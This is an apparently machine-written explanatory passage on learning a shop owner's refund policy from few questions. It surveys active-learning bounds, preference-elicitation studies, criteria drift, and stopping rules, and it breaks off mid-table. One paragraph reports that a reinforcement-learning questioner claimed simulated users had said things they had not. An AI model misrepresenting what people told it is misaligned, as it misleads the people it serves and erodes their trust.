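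The lower-order terms can matter more than the leading one. They remain even when the owner makes no mistakes, so they must cover at least the error-free requirement, which in the worst case is about $\min\{s, 1/\varepsilon\}$ for a list with star number $s$. That adds at least 3 for the eight policies. In the shop with 20 kinds and one possible exception, the leading term at a 5% target is only 4, but the lower-order terms are at least about 20. Hanneke's theorem therefore doesn't help an owner with 20 answers and a long list of possible exceptions. It does suggest that once the agents have found the kind of request that keeps producing surprises, they should focus their questions on it instead of on requests they already predict well.

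### Competing with the best possible strategy

Worst-case bounds don't measure how well the agents could do with their particular pool. Price and Zhou compare their algorithm with the best strategy for the same readings and mix of requests. If some strategy can reduce the error to a multiple of $\eta$ with $m^*$ questions, their algorithm needs at most about $m^* \ln N$ questions for $N$ readings. They also show that removing the logarithm is computationally intractable in general.

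One of their examples shows why rules based only on disagreement can need more answers. In refund terms, a pool has 128 requests that each separate one reading from all the others, and seven that each split the 128 readings in half. The readings disagree on every request, so A² draws mostly from the 128 less informative ones. Price and Zhou's algorithm concentrates on the other seven. It gives all readings equal weight at first, then multiplies a reading's weight by $e^{-1/5}$, or about 0.82, each time that reading predicts a verdict wrongly.

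This version is extremely cautious. For an owner who slips one time in ten, it takes 11 wrong predictions to divide the weight by nine, which Bayes' rule does after one. With such small steps, the agents would use up a budget of 20 answers before they had learned much. A reasonable compromise is to assume a slip rate of 20% when the true rate is nearer 10%, so that each wrong prediction divides the weight by four.

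A second precaution requires nothing extra. Price and Zhou describe eight cases and three readings. The first reading has a probability of 90% and approves every case. The second has a probability of nearly 10% and approves only the first four. The third has a probability of one in a million, refuses the first four, and approves three of the last four. The person would refuse the first four and approve the last four, so the third reading is the closest, with seven of eight verdicts right. But the two likely readings differ only on the last four cases, so the agents ask only about those. The first reading is right about all four, and the third, which is wrong about one, may become even less probable.

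Their remedy is to halve the combined weight of the leading cluster of readings when choosing the next question, without changing the recorded probabilities. Some questions are then about cases where the leading readings agree with each other but a less probable one disagrees. An owner with 50 answers can easily spare a few for this.

The guarantee applies only when $\varepsilon$ is larger than some constant times $\eta$. If the best reading is wrong 10% of the time and that constant were three, the theorem would not guarantee an overall error below 40%. The guarantee is more relevant when a reading fits almost every case and the few remaining errors may be in awkward places.

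### Milder errors and permission to abstain

The pessimistic bounds allow errors to fall anywhere. Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, the chance of a wrong answer stays clearly below 50% in every case, and the right reading is on the list. An owner with a 10% chance of error on every request meets this condition. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy report that the number of questions is then essentially the same as with error-free answers, apart from constant factors. This is why the repeated search for a price limit took 35 questions rather than thousands.

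Under Tsybakov noise, some answers can be close to coin flips as long as such cases are rare. Hanneke, Wang and Xu prove that the number of answers needed then grows as $d/\varepsilon^{2-\alpha}$ when cases are drawn at random, where $\alpha$ is near 1 if hard cases are very rare and near 0 if they are common. The owner's hesitation around $433 fits this condition if few items cost about that much, which the agents can check by counting the logged requests near the limit. If there are only a handful a month, they can stop the search early with little harm.

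When hard cases are common, the agents can decline to decide them. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy let a learner abstain at a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2} - p$ of a mistake. If a group of requests is so close to a coin flip that finding the owner's slight preference would take $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers, the learner abstains on the whole group and needs no answers about it. The total becomes roughly

$$\frac{d\,\theta}{p^2}\,\ln^2\!\Big(\frac{d}{p\,\varepsilon\,\delta}\Big)$$

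for a confidence of $1-\delta$, even if the errors are arbitrary and no reading fits. With a bounded coefficient, a stricter target then adds few questions.

The penalty for abstaining greatly affects $1/p^2$. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy emphasise that, in theory, it need only be slightly smaller than the average penalty for a random guess, such as 0.49 instead of 0.5. But $1/p^2$ is then 10,000. Suppose that a wrong refund decision costs the shop $10 and a member of staff can settle a request properly for $2.50. The penalty for abstaining is then a quarter of the penalty for a mistake, so $p$ is 0.25 and $1/p^2$ is 16. The agents should pass a request to staff whenever they estimate that their best guess has more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

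Abstention is for requests that stay unpredictable after several answers, not for avoiding questions that would tell the readings apart. The method in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) abstains only where the true answers are close to a fair coin, and so avoids noise-seeking. In the shop owner's case, that means no longer asking about lost parcels after two or three contradictory verdicts, sending future ones to staff, and using the remaining questions on requests about which the owner has a settled view.

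## How many answers real and simulated preference studies needed

Most of these bounds leave out constant factors, so an owner can't use them to work out whether 20 answers are enough. Experiments give a better idea of how many are needed. In several recent ones, a program learned someone's preferences from one to about 50 answers, often by offering two options and recording which the person chose.

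### Learning how much each feature matters

Such studies usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the version of the weighted readings for a choice between two options $y$ and $y'$:

$$P(y \text{ over } y') = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot (\phi(y) - \phi(y'))\big)$$

where $\phi$, $\theta$ and $\sigma$ are the features, weights and curve from before.

Suppose a customer returns a broken lamp late. A full refund would cost the shop $40 and earn a five-star review, while store credit would cost $20 and earn three stars. If the owner's score for an option rises by 0.8 for each star and falls by 0.5 for each $10, the refund scores 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the credit scores 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.4. The difference is 0.6, so the owner chooses the refund 65% of the time.

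Only differences between the options count. If both cost the shop $40, the owner's choice is no evidence of how much they care about money. The model also allows for mistakes, because a choice between nearly equal options is close to a coin flip.

From comparisons, the agents mainly learn how the weights relate to one another. In the lamp example, this is a single exchange rate, with one star worth $16 to the owner. If 100 exchange rates are equally plausible, the agents need at least $\log_2 100$, or 6.6, answers to find the right one, as with the refund limit. Each additional feature adds another exchange rate, so $d$ features give $100^{d-1}$ combinations and require at least $6.6 \times (d-1)$ answers. That is about 60 for ten features and about 420 for 64, even if the owner never makes a mistake.

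*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives the general version of this argument. Estimating the weights to within $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $d \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons. Only features that vary independently increase the number of comparisons needed. If the shop's expensive items are always its heavy ones, the agents can't separate the weight on price from the weight on heaviness, but they don't need to as long as the pattern holds.

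### Finding the best of a fixed set

Often the agents don't need precise weights. An owner who wants a standard reply to late returns, for example, only has to find the best of 20 drafts. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method for this kind of problem.

1. Fit the weights to the answers so far. The option with the highest score is the current favourite.
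2. Look through all the weights that are still plausible for the option that could beat the favourite by the most. This is its strongest remaining rival.
3. If the rival could lead by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, stop and return the favourite.
4. Otherwise, ask the person to choose between the two, discard all weights that favour the loser, and repeat.

Step 4 treats every answer as error-free. A more cautious version keeps any weights that explain the answers almost as well as the best-fitting ones do. For the cautious version, Pădurean and colleagues prove that with confidence $1-\delta$ the number of comparisons $\tau$ satisfies

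$$\tau \;\lesssim\; \Omega K^2 \ln(\Omega K^2), \qquad \Omega = \frac{S^2 \kappa}{\max\{\varepsilon, \Delta\}^2}\Big(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of options, $S$ limits the size of the weights, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the scores of any two options. The factor $\kappa$ is large when some choices are nearly certain. Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of features at most doubles the bound, while doubling the number of options quadruples it. The bound is useless as a forecast because, for 64 features, 20 options and a tolerance of 0.5, it exceeds 20 million comparisons before constant factors.

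The experiments needed far fewer. GPT-4o-mini played users with different tastes, and the options were answers or pictures that other models generated. The table shows the results at the strictest setting, $\varepsilon = 0$. The percentages are how often the simulated user preferred the chosen option to the model's default answer.

| Task | Features | Options | Comparisons | Preferred to default | Cautious version, after 199 comparisons |
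|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 64 | 20 | 19 | 99% | 85% |
| Travel | 64 | 20 | 21 | 100% | 77% |
| General questions | 64 | 20 | 21 | 96% | 72% |
| Images | 512 | 40 | 49 | 95% | 59% |

In every run, the cautious version was still asking for comparisons when it reached the limit of 199. The version that assumed error-free answers therefore used at least 150 fewer comparisons in the image task and at least 178 fewer on the general questions, and it made better choices. But the simulated user always gave its most probable answer, so it probably contradicted itself less than a person would. An owner who answers wrongly one time in ten has only an 11% chance of answering 21 questions correctly in a row, and less than a 1% chance of answering 49 correctly. A wrong answer doesn't always change the result, but it can eliminate the best option.

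The counts also depend less on the number of features than they appear to. In a simple knockout, where the winner of each comparison is compared with the next option, a consistent user finds the best of 20 options in 19 comparisons and the best of 40 in 39. UserAlign at its strictest setting needed at least as many. When there are more features than options, some set of weights usually fits any order of preference, so one answer logically implies little about the remaining options.

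UserAlign needs fewer questions because it stops early. With a tolerance of 0.5, it averaged only five comparisons on the general questions, and the simulated user still preferred its choice 85% of the time. It also works on large sets. Given 1,000 food suggestions, it found one that beat the default 97% of the time after 20 comparisons, versus 83% when it compared random pairs. A knockout would have taken 999 comparisons, but it would have found the best suggestion rather than a good one.

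Ranking every option is harder than finding one good one. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so ranking them takes at least 62 comparisons in general. Jamieson and Nowak proved in 2011 that describing the options by a few features can greatly reduce this number. They place $n$ options in a space with $d$ dimensions and assume that a person ranks them by their distance from an ideal point. The number of possible rankings then grows only like $n^{2d}$. For 20 options and two dimensions, that is about 160,000, which lowers the minimum to around 18 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Their method chooses which pairs to compare, and the average number of comparisons it needs grows like $d \log n$. If the pairs were chosen at random, the person would have to judge almost all 190 possible pairs.

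### Starting from what other people want

Choices by other people can reduce the number of weights the agents have to learn. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* describes PReF, a learned space of the kind discussed earlier, which gives user $i$ the score

$$r_i(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\, \phi_j(y)$$

for an option $y$. Here the $\phi_j$ are $J$ shared base scores, learned from many people's choices, and the $\lambda_{ij}$ are the user's own weights. In a test with 40 answers per user, using more than six base scores improved predictions very little. Six weights have five exchange rates between them. Finding each to one part in ten takes at least 17 error-free answers, compared with more than 200 for 64 separate weights.

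The researchers then tried PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose between two chatbot answers 30 times, and PReF learned from the first 15 choices. In the last 15, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time. With so few people, the true figure could be between 57% and 77%. The base scores came from simulated users who differed in simple ways, such as preferring long or short answers, so data from real people might have worked better.

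Patterns learned from other people's answers can quickly help a program learn one person's values. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. The program learns to represent each respondent as a position in a 32-dimensional space, with a measure of uncertainty. It chooses questions by expected predictive information gain and updates the position after each answer. It then uses the position to adjust a language model's internal activity so that the model answers as that person would.

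The researchers trained the program on 3,956 respondents and tested it on 848 others, with 131 questions to choose from. They measured how much of the benefit of having all of a respondent's answers the program could get from only a few. One answer gave 43.5% of that benefit and two gave 70.1%. Answers to such surveys tend to be correlated. The strongest pattern in VISTA's adjustments linked religious values with views on immigration, science and technology, so an answer about one can help predict the others. Refund preferences may be less closely connected. An owner's view of late returns is probably some evidence of their view of missing photos, but it is little help in predicting their view of worn swimwear.

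*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to how people want an AI to explain things, such as in a formal tone or with plenty of worked examples. For each problem, its method, CAPE, considered 15 such criteria, of which a typical user cared about only two to four. It learned from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asked a new user about five criteria, predicted the rest, and passed the profile to GPT-4.1, which wrote the explanation.

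Another AI judge scored how well each explanation suited the user. In the table, 0% is the score for an explanation written with no information about the user's preferences, and 100% is the score for one written from the user's complete profile.

| Subject | Average profile, no questions | Reinforcement learning, five questions | CAPE, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73% | 71% | 77% |
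| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Social situations | 82% | 71% | 87% |
| Common sense | 72% | 55% | 78% |
| Average | 75.5% | 68.5% | 80.8% |

Reinforcement learning trained a language model to ask questions, using a reward based on the final explanation. That reward doesn't show which of the five questions helped. The trained model ended up asking nearly everyone the same questions. On one medical problem, it asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, and only one of them cared about anything those questions covered. CAPE learned from every rating in every profile, so it learned directly which preferences predicted others. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE chose different follow-up questions 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for the trained model.

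### How much the choice of questions mattered

Bose and colleagues also kept the population model and changed only the rule for choosing questions. Random selection, uncertainty sampling and information gain had average scores within 0.03 of each other in every subject on the judge's five-point scale, and random selection was slightly ahead in mathematics. In a related comparison, five adaptively chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and a complete one, while five random questions closed 21%. Random selection needed a sixth question to match the result of five adaptive ones.

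Removing the population model did much more harm. Without the links between preferences, CAPE's results stayed close to those of the average profile no matter how many questions it asked. Each answer then gave information about only one criterion, often one the user didn't care about.

That doesn't mean refund agents can pick requests at random. Bose and colleagues had already narrowed each problem down to its 15 most relevant criteria, which left no obviously useless questions to pick. A refund log where nine requests in ten are clear-cut would contain many such questions. Choosing well also helped more in PReF's tests, where random selection needed more than 40 questions to match the results of 15 questions about the pairs of answers for which the user's preference was most uncertain. BED-LLM succeeded less often without the leftover-entropy term, which is further evidence that selection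 can matter.

The difference probably depends on how much each answer reveals about the others. If almost any answer is informative about the whole profile, it hardly matters which question comes first. Agents with good data from similar shops should therefore focus more on the population model, while agents that start with only the owner's sentence should focus more on the selection rule.

### What the percentages measure

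CAPE scored 80.8% after five questions, but the average profile scored 75.5% with no questions, so the answers added about five points. Reinforcement learning scored 68.5%, which was worse than not asking. An owner assessing such a system should compare its score with what it would have scored without any answers.

VISTA's 70.1% is a share of a small improvement. In a separate test on the same respondents, knowing all of a person's recorded answers (about 130) raised the accuracy of the program's own predictions from 72.7% to 78.9%. If the improvement in the short-questionnaire test was about the same size, two answers added roughly four percentage points. The language model improved even less, from 63.3% to 64.9%. Always giving the most common answer would have been right on 73% of the test items, more often than the language model.

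The results were weaker on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about medicine, risk and whether the world is safe. Xu and colleagues tested whether the part of the program they had trained on the World Values Survey would work on this new questionnaire. Personal information raised the language model's accuracy by 2.4 points to 63.3%, while always choosing the most common answer was right 62% of the time. In the test with few questions, VISTA was behind a standard adaptive questionnaire after three answers and ahead after ten, and neither was clearly better overall. Patterns learned from one population may not predict answers well in another population or on a different subject.

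Even perfect knowledge of a preference may not produce accurate predictions. Xu and colleagues also tested VISTA on simulated diners who chose between meals with some randomness. A program that knew a diner's exact tastes would have predicted only 66% of the choices. For refunds, the agents can estimate this limit on accuracy by showing the owner a few cases twice, a week apart, and checking how often the verdicts match.

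### Simulated users and real decisions

CAPE's users were language models, each with a written list of preferences. Such a model can look up its answer or say that it has no strong preference, whereas a shop owner may never have thought about the question and may answer differently when tired. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users are noisier and less consistent, and that their preferences change.

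Simulated users can also hide a method's faults. When Bose and colleagues made their simulated users more talkative, the questioner trained by reinforcement learning began to claim they had said things they hadn't, with openings such as "You mentioned...". The simulated users went along with this. An owner would probably notice, and might stop trusting the agents.

Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign on simulated and real users. On the food questions, the simulated users preferred its choice to the default every time, after an average of 11 comparisons. The researchers then paid 960 people for 7.5-minute sessions on either food or images. Some answered as a character described to them, and others followed their own tastes.

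| Users | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, playing a character | 10 | 89% | 78% |
| Food, own tastes | 10 | 86% | 77% |
| Images, playing a character | 20 | 90% | 82% |
| Images, own tastes | 20 | 82% | 79% |

The percentages are again how often people preferred the method's choice to the default. People liked the results, which is the best evidence here that 10 or 20 comparisons can be enough for a simple matter of taste. But when people used their own tastes, the advantage over random pairs was nine points for food and three for images. Each group had only 120 sessions, so either difference could be due to chance.

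Survey answers are further from decisions than a choice between dinner suggestions, which is about something the person will get. Xu and colleagues warn that people's values are only modestly related to their behaviour. General moral values, for instance, predict everyday conduct less well than values tied to a particular situation. An owner who agrees that customers deserve trust may still refuse a refund on a $400 coat with no photo. The agents can use questions about trust to come up with possible readings, but they should use concrete refund requests to decide between them.

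### Principals who differ from most people

Knowledge of other people helps most when the principal resembles them. On the World Values Survey items where a respondent disagreed with the majority, the language model was right only 41% of the time, even with all of that person's recorded answers. This was six points better than without personal information, but the model still predicted the majority's answer more often than not. On PrimeX, the equivalent figure was 24%, an improvement of 11 points, but personal information also lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on the items where people agreed with the majority.

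*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* later found a similar weakness in PReF. When users' preferences were very diverse, PReF predicted 94% of choices correctly for users in its training data but only 81% for new ones. A plain Bradley–Terry baseline reached 90.5% on the new users. The paper's own method, which tracks its uncertainty about each user, reached 95%, so a population model can work for diverse users if it doesn't become certain too soon.

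Suppose that 99% of other shops' owners refuse a fourth refund in a year, but this owner would approve it. If the agents started from even odds, asking an owner who answers wrongly one time in ten would have an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. If they start out 99% sure that the owner would refuse, the expected gain is only 0.02 bits, so they will probably ask about something else. They would then wrongly refuse about 50 requests a month in the earlier log. If they do ask, refusal is still the likelier policy after two approvals. A third raises the probability that the owner is willing to overlook frequent refunds to 88%.

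The agents can limit this problem by capping any starting probability based on other shops' data at 90%. The question about a fourth refund is then worth 0.21 bits, and two approvals bring the right policy to 90%. If the owner is typical, the cap does little harm, because a single refusal raises the agents' confidence from 90% to about 99%.

Agents should also watch for signs that the owner is unusual in general. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how well a person's answers fit the patterns in the population and asking more questions when the fit is poor, though they haven't tested this. A simple version counts surprises, meaning verdicts that differ from the expected ones, among the first five. If each expected verdict had at least a 90% chance based on the other shops' data, a typical owner would produce two or more surprises at most about 8% of the time. An agent that sees two should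 return to equal starting probabilities, update them with the verdicts it already has, and use the result to choose the remaining questions.

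## When judging cases changes what the principal wants

All the counts so far assume that the principal has a fixed intent and that the questions only uncover it. Formally, a single reading $r$ explains every verdict $v_1, \dots, v_n$ on the cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$P(r \mid v_1, \dots, v_n) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(v_t \mid r, x_t)$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Under this formula, the first verdict counts as much as the last, and the order of the cases makes no difference. Neither is safe to assume if the owner's intent changes along the way, and judging the cases may itself cause the change.

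*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this problem concept evolution. People who label items for a program, such as marking emails as spam or not spam, can change their idea of the category as they go, which makes their labels inconsistent.

### Grading changes the criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed something similar and named it criteria drift. They had built EvalGen, a tool for checking language model outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria for a good output and writes several automatic checks for each criterion. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

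Nine people who built language-model products professionally tried it for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The standard task was to check a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people need criteria to grade outputs, but must grade some to work out what their criteria are.

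For refunds, adding a criterion has different consequences from reinterpreting one. Suppose the owner sees a refund request for worn swimwear for the first time and decides never to grant such requests. The agents need a new reading, but the verdicts on lamps and mugs still stand. Now suppose the owner has been refusing claims "without evidence" and decides that a courier's damage report counts as evidence. Some of the earlier refusals no longer reflect what the owner wants, and the agents shouldn't learn from them.

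The study was small and had no comparison group that saw different outputs. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants kept adapting them to the outputs they saw. They may be right, but a single session isn't enough to tell.

### Criteria written before and after seeing examples

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the two stages. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant read a request to a chatbot, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. The participant then read three models' answers and revised or added criteria.

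After seeing the answers, people wrote roughly as many new or revised criteria as they had written before. The topics also changed. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had seen some answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2. The criteria from experts, ordinary users and language models also became more alike in the second stage, because all three groups wrote about features of the answers they had just read.

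Drift may be weaker when people see a summary of the whole collection first. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a system in which a language model compares pairs of records, such as student essays, and derives a list of scoring criteria from the reasons it gives. In a preliminary study, 12 people used a simpler tool without this list and discovered their criteria gradually. Eight experts then used Attune. Each added or deleted a few criteria near the start and rarely went back to the list, though they kept adjusting how the criteria affected the scores.

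One explanation is that drift comes largely from not knowing what the collection contains; another is that people given a ready-made list stop looking for what it omits. The two studies used different people and tools, so they can't show which explanation is right. Still, the shop owner would need only a minute to look through the eight groups of requests and their counts before giving a first verdict. One essay grader in the Attune study remarked that it is easy to be harsh on the first couple of essays when working without a rubric or with one written in advance. A drawback of the overview is that it uses the agents' own categories, which may influence what the owner pays attention to.

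### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured instability directly in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another to decide which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the details in a different order to make them harder to recognise.

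On average, people departed from their own usual answer 10–18% of the time on the controversial choices, and 1% of the time or less on the uncontroversial choices in the second study. An error rate of one in ten is therefore plausible for an owner's difficult cases but probably too high for easy ones.

Accidental taps explain little of this inconsistency. Participants meant what they chose at the time, even if they chose differently the next day. In the second study, they saw a window for confirming each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, but 12–14% of their answers to the controversial choices differed from their usual ones.

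A person's answers can be unstable even if their standards haven't moved in one direction. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart, among other AI-generated ideas. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant, so the title overstates the result. Individual ratings were so noisy that a person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change was clearly more than noise.

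The researchers also found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. If owners are like the people studied, they may become stricter or more lenient overall while still caring about the same things. Under the earlier scoring rule, a request starts at +3 and loses 2 points for each doubtful thing. If the owner becomes more lenient and the starting score rises to +4, the chance of approval for a late request with no photo rises from 27% to 50%. For a request with nothing doubtful, it rises only from 95% to 98%. A borderline case is therefore much better than a clear one for detecting a general shift in leniency.

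### Discovering a preference or creating one

Psychologists call a preference constructed if people form it while choosing. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, cite several studies of this, including one by Hoeffler and Ariely from 1999. They conclude that people's first few choices in an unfamiliar situation can be unstable and may not match what they eventually prefer. By that reasoning, someone who has handled refunds for ten years should judge refund cases more consistently than someone whose shop opens next week.

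But a changed verdict doesn't prove that a preference is new. One dietitian in Szymanski and colleagues' study read an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, then added a criterion to exclude both. The dietitian had probably long disapproved of these diets but hadn't thought to mention them. The same dietitian also asked for bulleted lists of foods after seeing well-formatted answers. That looks more like a preference the examples created, though they may only have reminded the dietitian of an old one. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the drift is real and how much is overfitting to the outputs people happened to see.

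The evidence on order effects is mixed. Zhang, Wang and Chen found no significant effect on the repeated idea's rating from its position in the survey or the quality of the ideas before it. But one EvalGen participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, and an owner who does this lets the first case decide the later ones.

An experiment could help distinguish discovery from construction. Suppose a retail chain randomly assigns 40 store managers to two groups. One group judges mostly suspicious claims and the other mostly honest ones. Both groups then judge the same ten new requests. If the first group is stricter, the cases have affected the verdicts, but its members may just have discovered a concern about fraud that the others haven't had reason to think about. So each group should next judge the cases the other group saw, followed by another ten new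 requests. The gap should mostly close if the managers were discovering what they already wanted, and persist if the first set of cases created their preferences.

None of these studies did this. Szymanski and colleagues showed everyone in a field the same answers, so both explanations predict the convergence they found.

The question matters more when agents choose the cases, because selection rules favour doubtful requests. Judging ten suspicious claims in a row might make an owner stricter, even though nine in ten of the shop's requests are clear-cut. If owners' verdicts depend on which other cases they have seen, the agents are partly setting the refund policy by choosing what to show. The agents should mix in some ordinary requests and record which cases they showed and in what order.

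### How strict elimination loses the right reading

Suppose the agents remove every reading that fails to predict a verdict. The owner first refuses case B, the late request, which removes readings 2, 5, 6 and 8. The owner then refuses two on-time requests, one with no photo and one from a customer asking for a fourth refund. Only reading 1, which allows no exceptions, is left.

Over the next week, the owner reads some late customers' explanations and decides that lateness doesn't matter after all. The owner now wants reading 2, but the agents removed it after the first verdict, and no further question can bring it back, just as after a slip. The agents also have no reason to ask, since every case has zero expected information gain when only one reading is left. They will keep refusing the 70 requests a month that are late but otherwise fine. If they did ask about another one, the owner's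 approval would leave the list of readings empty without showing why.

Reading 2 would stay on the list under Bayes' rule. If the owner errs one time in ten, the refusal of case B leaves a 10% chance that the owner overlooks lateness. One later approval raises that chance back to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%.

A program that relies on probabilities alone still recovers slowly when it has many old verdicts. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, a person's preferences changed once, partway through up to 50 comparisons. With five features, choosing questions by information gain recovered well and overtook random questions within about 20 comparisons of the change. With ten features and a drastic change, it did no better than random questions and sometimes worse. But the program weighted old and new answers equally when it fitted the preferences, so the simulations don't show how well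 choosing by information gain would have done if the program had discounted old answers.

### Giving old verdicts less weight

One way to discount old verdicts is to allow for a change of mind before each new question. If $h$ is the chance that the owner's intent has been reset since the last question, and $P_0$ is the starting probability, the agents first calculate

$$P_{\text{new}}(r) = (1-h)\,P_{\text{old}}(r) + h\,P_0(r)$$

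and then apply Bayes' rule to the next verdict as usual. This keeps every reading on the list, because none can fall below $h$ times its starting probability before a question.

The table shows the probability that the owner overlooks lateness, given five refusals of late requests followed by up to three approvals. The owner errs one time in ten, and the starting probability is 50%.

| Verdicts on late requests | All verdicts count equally | $h$ = 5% |
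|---|---|---|
| five refusals | 0.002% | 0.3% |
| then one approval | 0.02% | 21% |
| then two approvals | 0.1% | 72% |
| then three approvals | 1.2% | 96% |

If the owner has changed their mind, the second column of probabilities reflects the change after two or three verdicts, while the first takes five approvals to return to 50%. But mistaken verdicts also affect the second column more. A single mistaken approval raises the probability to 21% instead of 0.02%, and the agents may use another question to check. They also have to guess $h$. A low value suits an experienced owner, and a higher one suits a new shop or a long gap between questions.

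### Telling a slip from a change of mind

A slip is about as likely in one session as in another, but after a real change of mind, the owner's answers mostly agree within each session and differ between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues' second study repeated its six choices twice in every session, which is the right design for distinguishing slips from changes of mind.

Suppose the agents ask about late requests on two consecutive Mondays. They think there is a 5% chance that the owner's view of lateness changes in between, and the owner makes a mistake one time in ten.

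| First Monday | Second Monday | Chance of a real change |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | approve | 19% |
| refuse, refuse | approve, approve | 68% |
| refuse three times | approve three times | 95% |
| refuse, approve | refuse, approve | 5% |

A single reversal is therefore more likely to be a slip, but with two answers each week, a change becomes the better explanation. The last row is not evidence of a change, but it suggests the owner may be undecided about lateness. Varying the wording guards against persistent errors here too.

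A limit of 20 questions leaves room for few repeats. Zhang, Wang and Chen repeated only one idea because their survey already took 20–30 minutes. The refund agents could use two of the ten questions set aside for informative cases to repeat earlier cases. One should repeat the early case whose verdict ruled out the most readings, and the other should repeat a borderline case to check for a general shift in leniency. If either verdict changes, the agents can ask about that kind of request again.

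### Asking the owner about the conflict

It may be quicker to show the owner both verdicts: "Last Monday you refused a lamp returned 34 days after delivery. Today you approved one returned after 35 days. Which should we follow from now on?" The answers should include "both, because the cases differ" and "I'm not sure". The first answer means the agents are probably missing a reading. If the owner gives the second, the agents should send such requests to staff for now.

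The agents should get the new verdict before mentioning the old one, so the owner doesn't answer just to be consistent. Even then, some owners will defend whichever verdict sounds more principled. Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, puts less pressure on people by letting them group and tag similar items as they go. An owner could put all the lost-parcel cases in one group and decide on them together later, though sorting takes extra time.

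Once the owner confirms a change, the agents can revise their past verdicts without starting again. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) describes a method that sorts past cases affected by a new definition into those it can settle automatically and those that remain ambiguous, then refers a selection of the ambiguous ones to a person. For example, if the owner decides that a courier's damage report counts as evidence, the agents can correct old verdicts on their own where the report is clear. They need to ask only about a few claims where the report is vague, such as "box dented, contents not checked".

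To check for order effects, the agents can show some of the same cases again in a different order. Suppose the owner refuses a late lamp straight after judging three fraudulent claims, then approves a similar one a week later after three honest claims. The agents can show a third late lamp after three more fraudulent claims. Another refusal suggests that the order is affecting the verdicts, while an approval suggests that the owner has changed their mind, although a slip could produce either result. This takes 12 verdicts for one kind of request, so it is feasible with 50 answers but not with 20. With 20, the agents can shuffle the cases within each batch, which needs no extra verdicts and stops all the suspicious claims from arriving together.

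## When to stop asking and how to check the result

Every check on the owner's verdicts requires more verdicts, so the agents need a rule for when to stop asking. They also need to find out how often their learned policy is wrong, which requires a different kind of question.

### Four stopping rules

The simplest rule is a fixed budget, such as 20 verdicts. The owner knows in advance how long the questions will take, but the agents ask just as many when the owner's wishes are simple as when they are complicated. Three other rules depend on what the agents have learned:

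- A threshold on remaining gain stops the questions when even the best case left has a low expected information gain.
- A threshold on posterior spread stops them when the agents are sure enough which reading is right.
- A limit on regret stops them when the chosen policy can't be much worse than the best one, whichever remaining reading is right.

Regret is the loss from adopting one policy when another would have been better. If $R$ is the set of readings still possible and $U(d,r)$ is how good policy $d$ is when reading $r$ is right, the minimax regret is

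$$\mathrm{MMR} = \min_d \, \max_{r \in R} \Big[ \max_{d'} U(d', r) - U(d, r) \Big]$$

The agents adopt the policy whose worst possible regret is smallest. They keep asking until that regret falls below a set tolerance, as *RIGA* (2023) describes.

Suppose an owner who never errs approves a late request, then one with no photo, then a fourth refund. The last column of the table shows how many wrong decisions the agents would make in a month of 2,000 requests if they had to adopt one of the eight policies.

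| Verdicts so far | Uncertainty left | Best remaining gain | Worst-case wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 170 |
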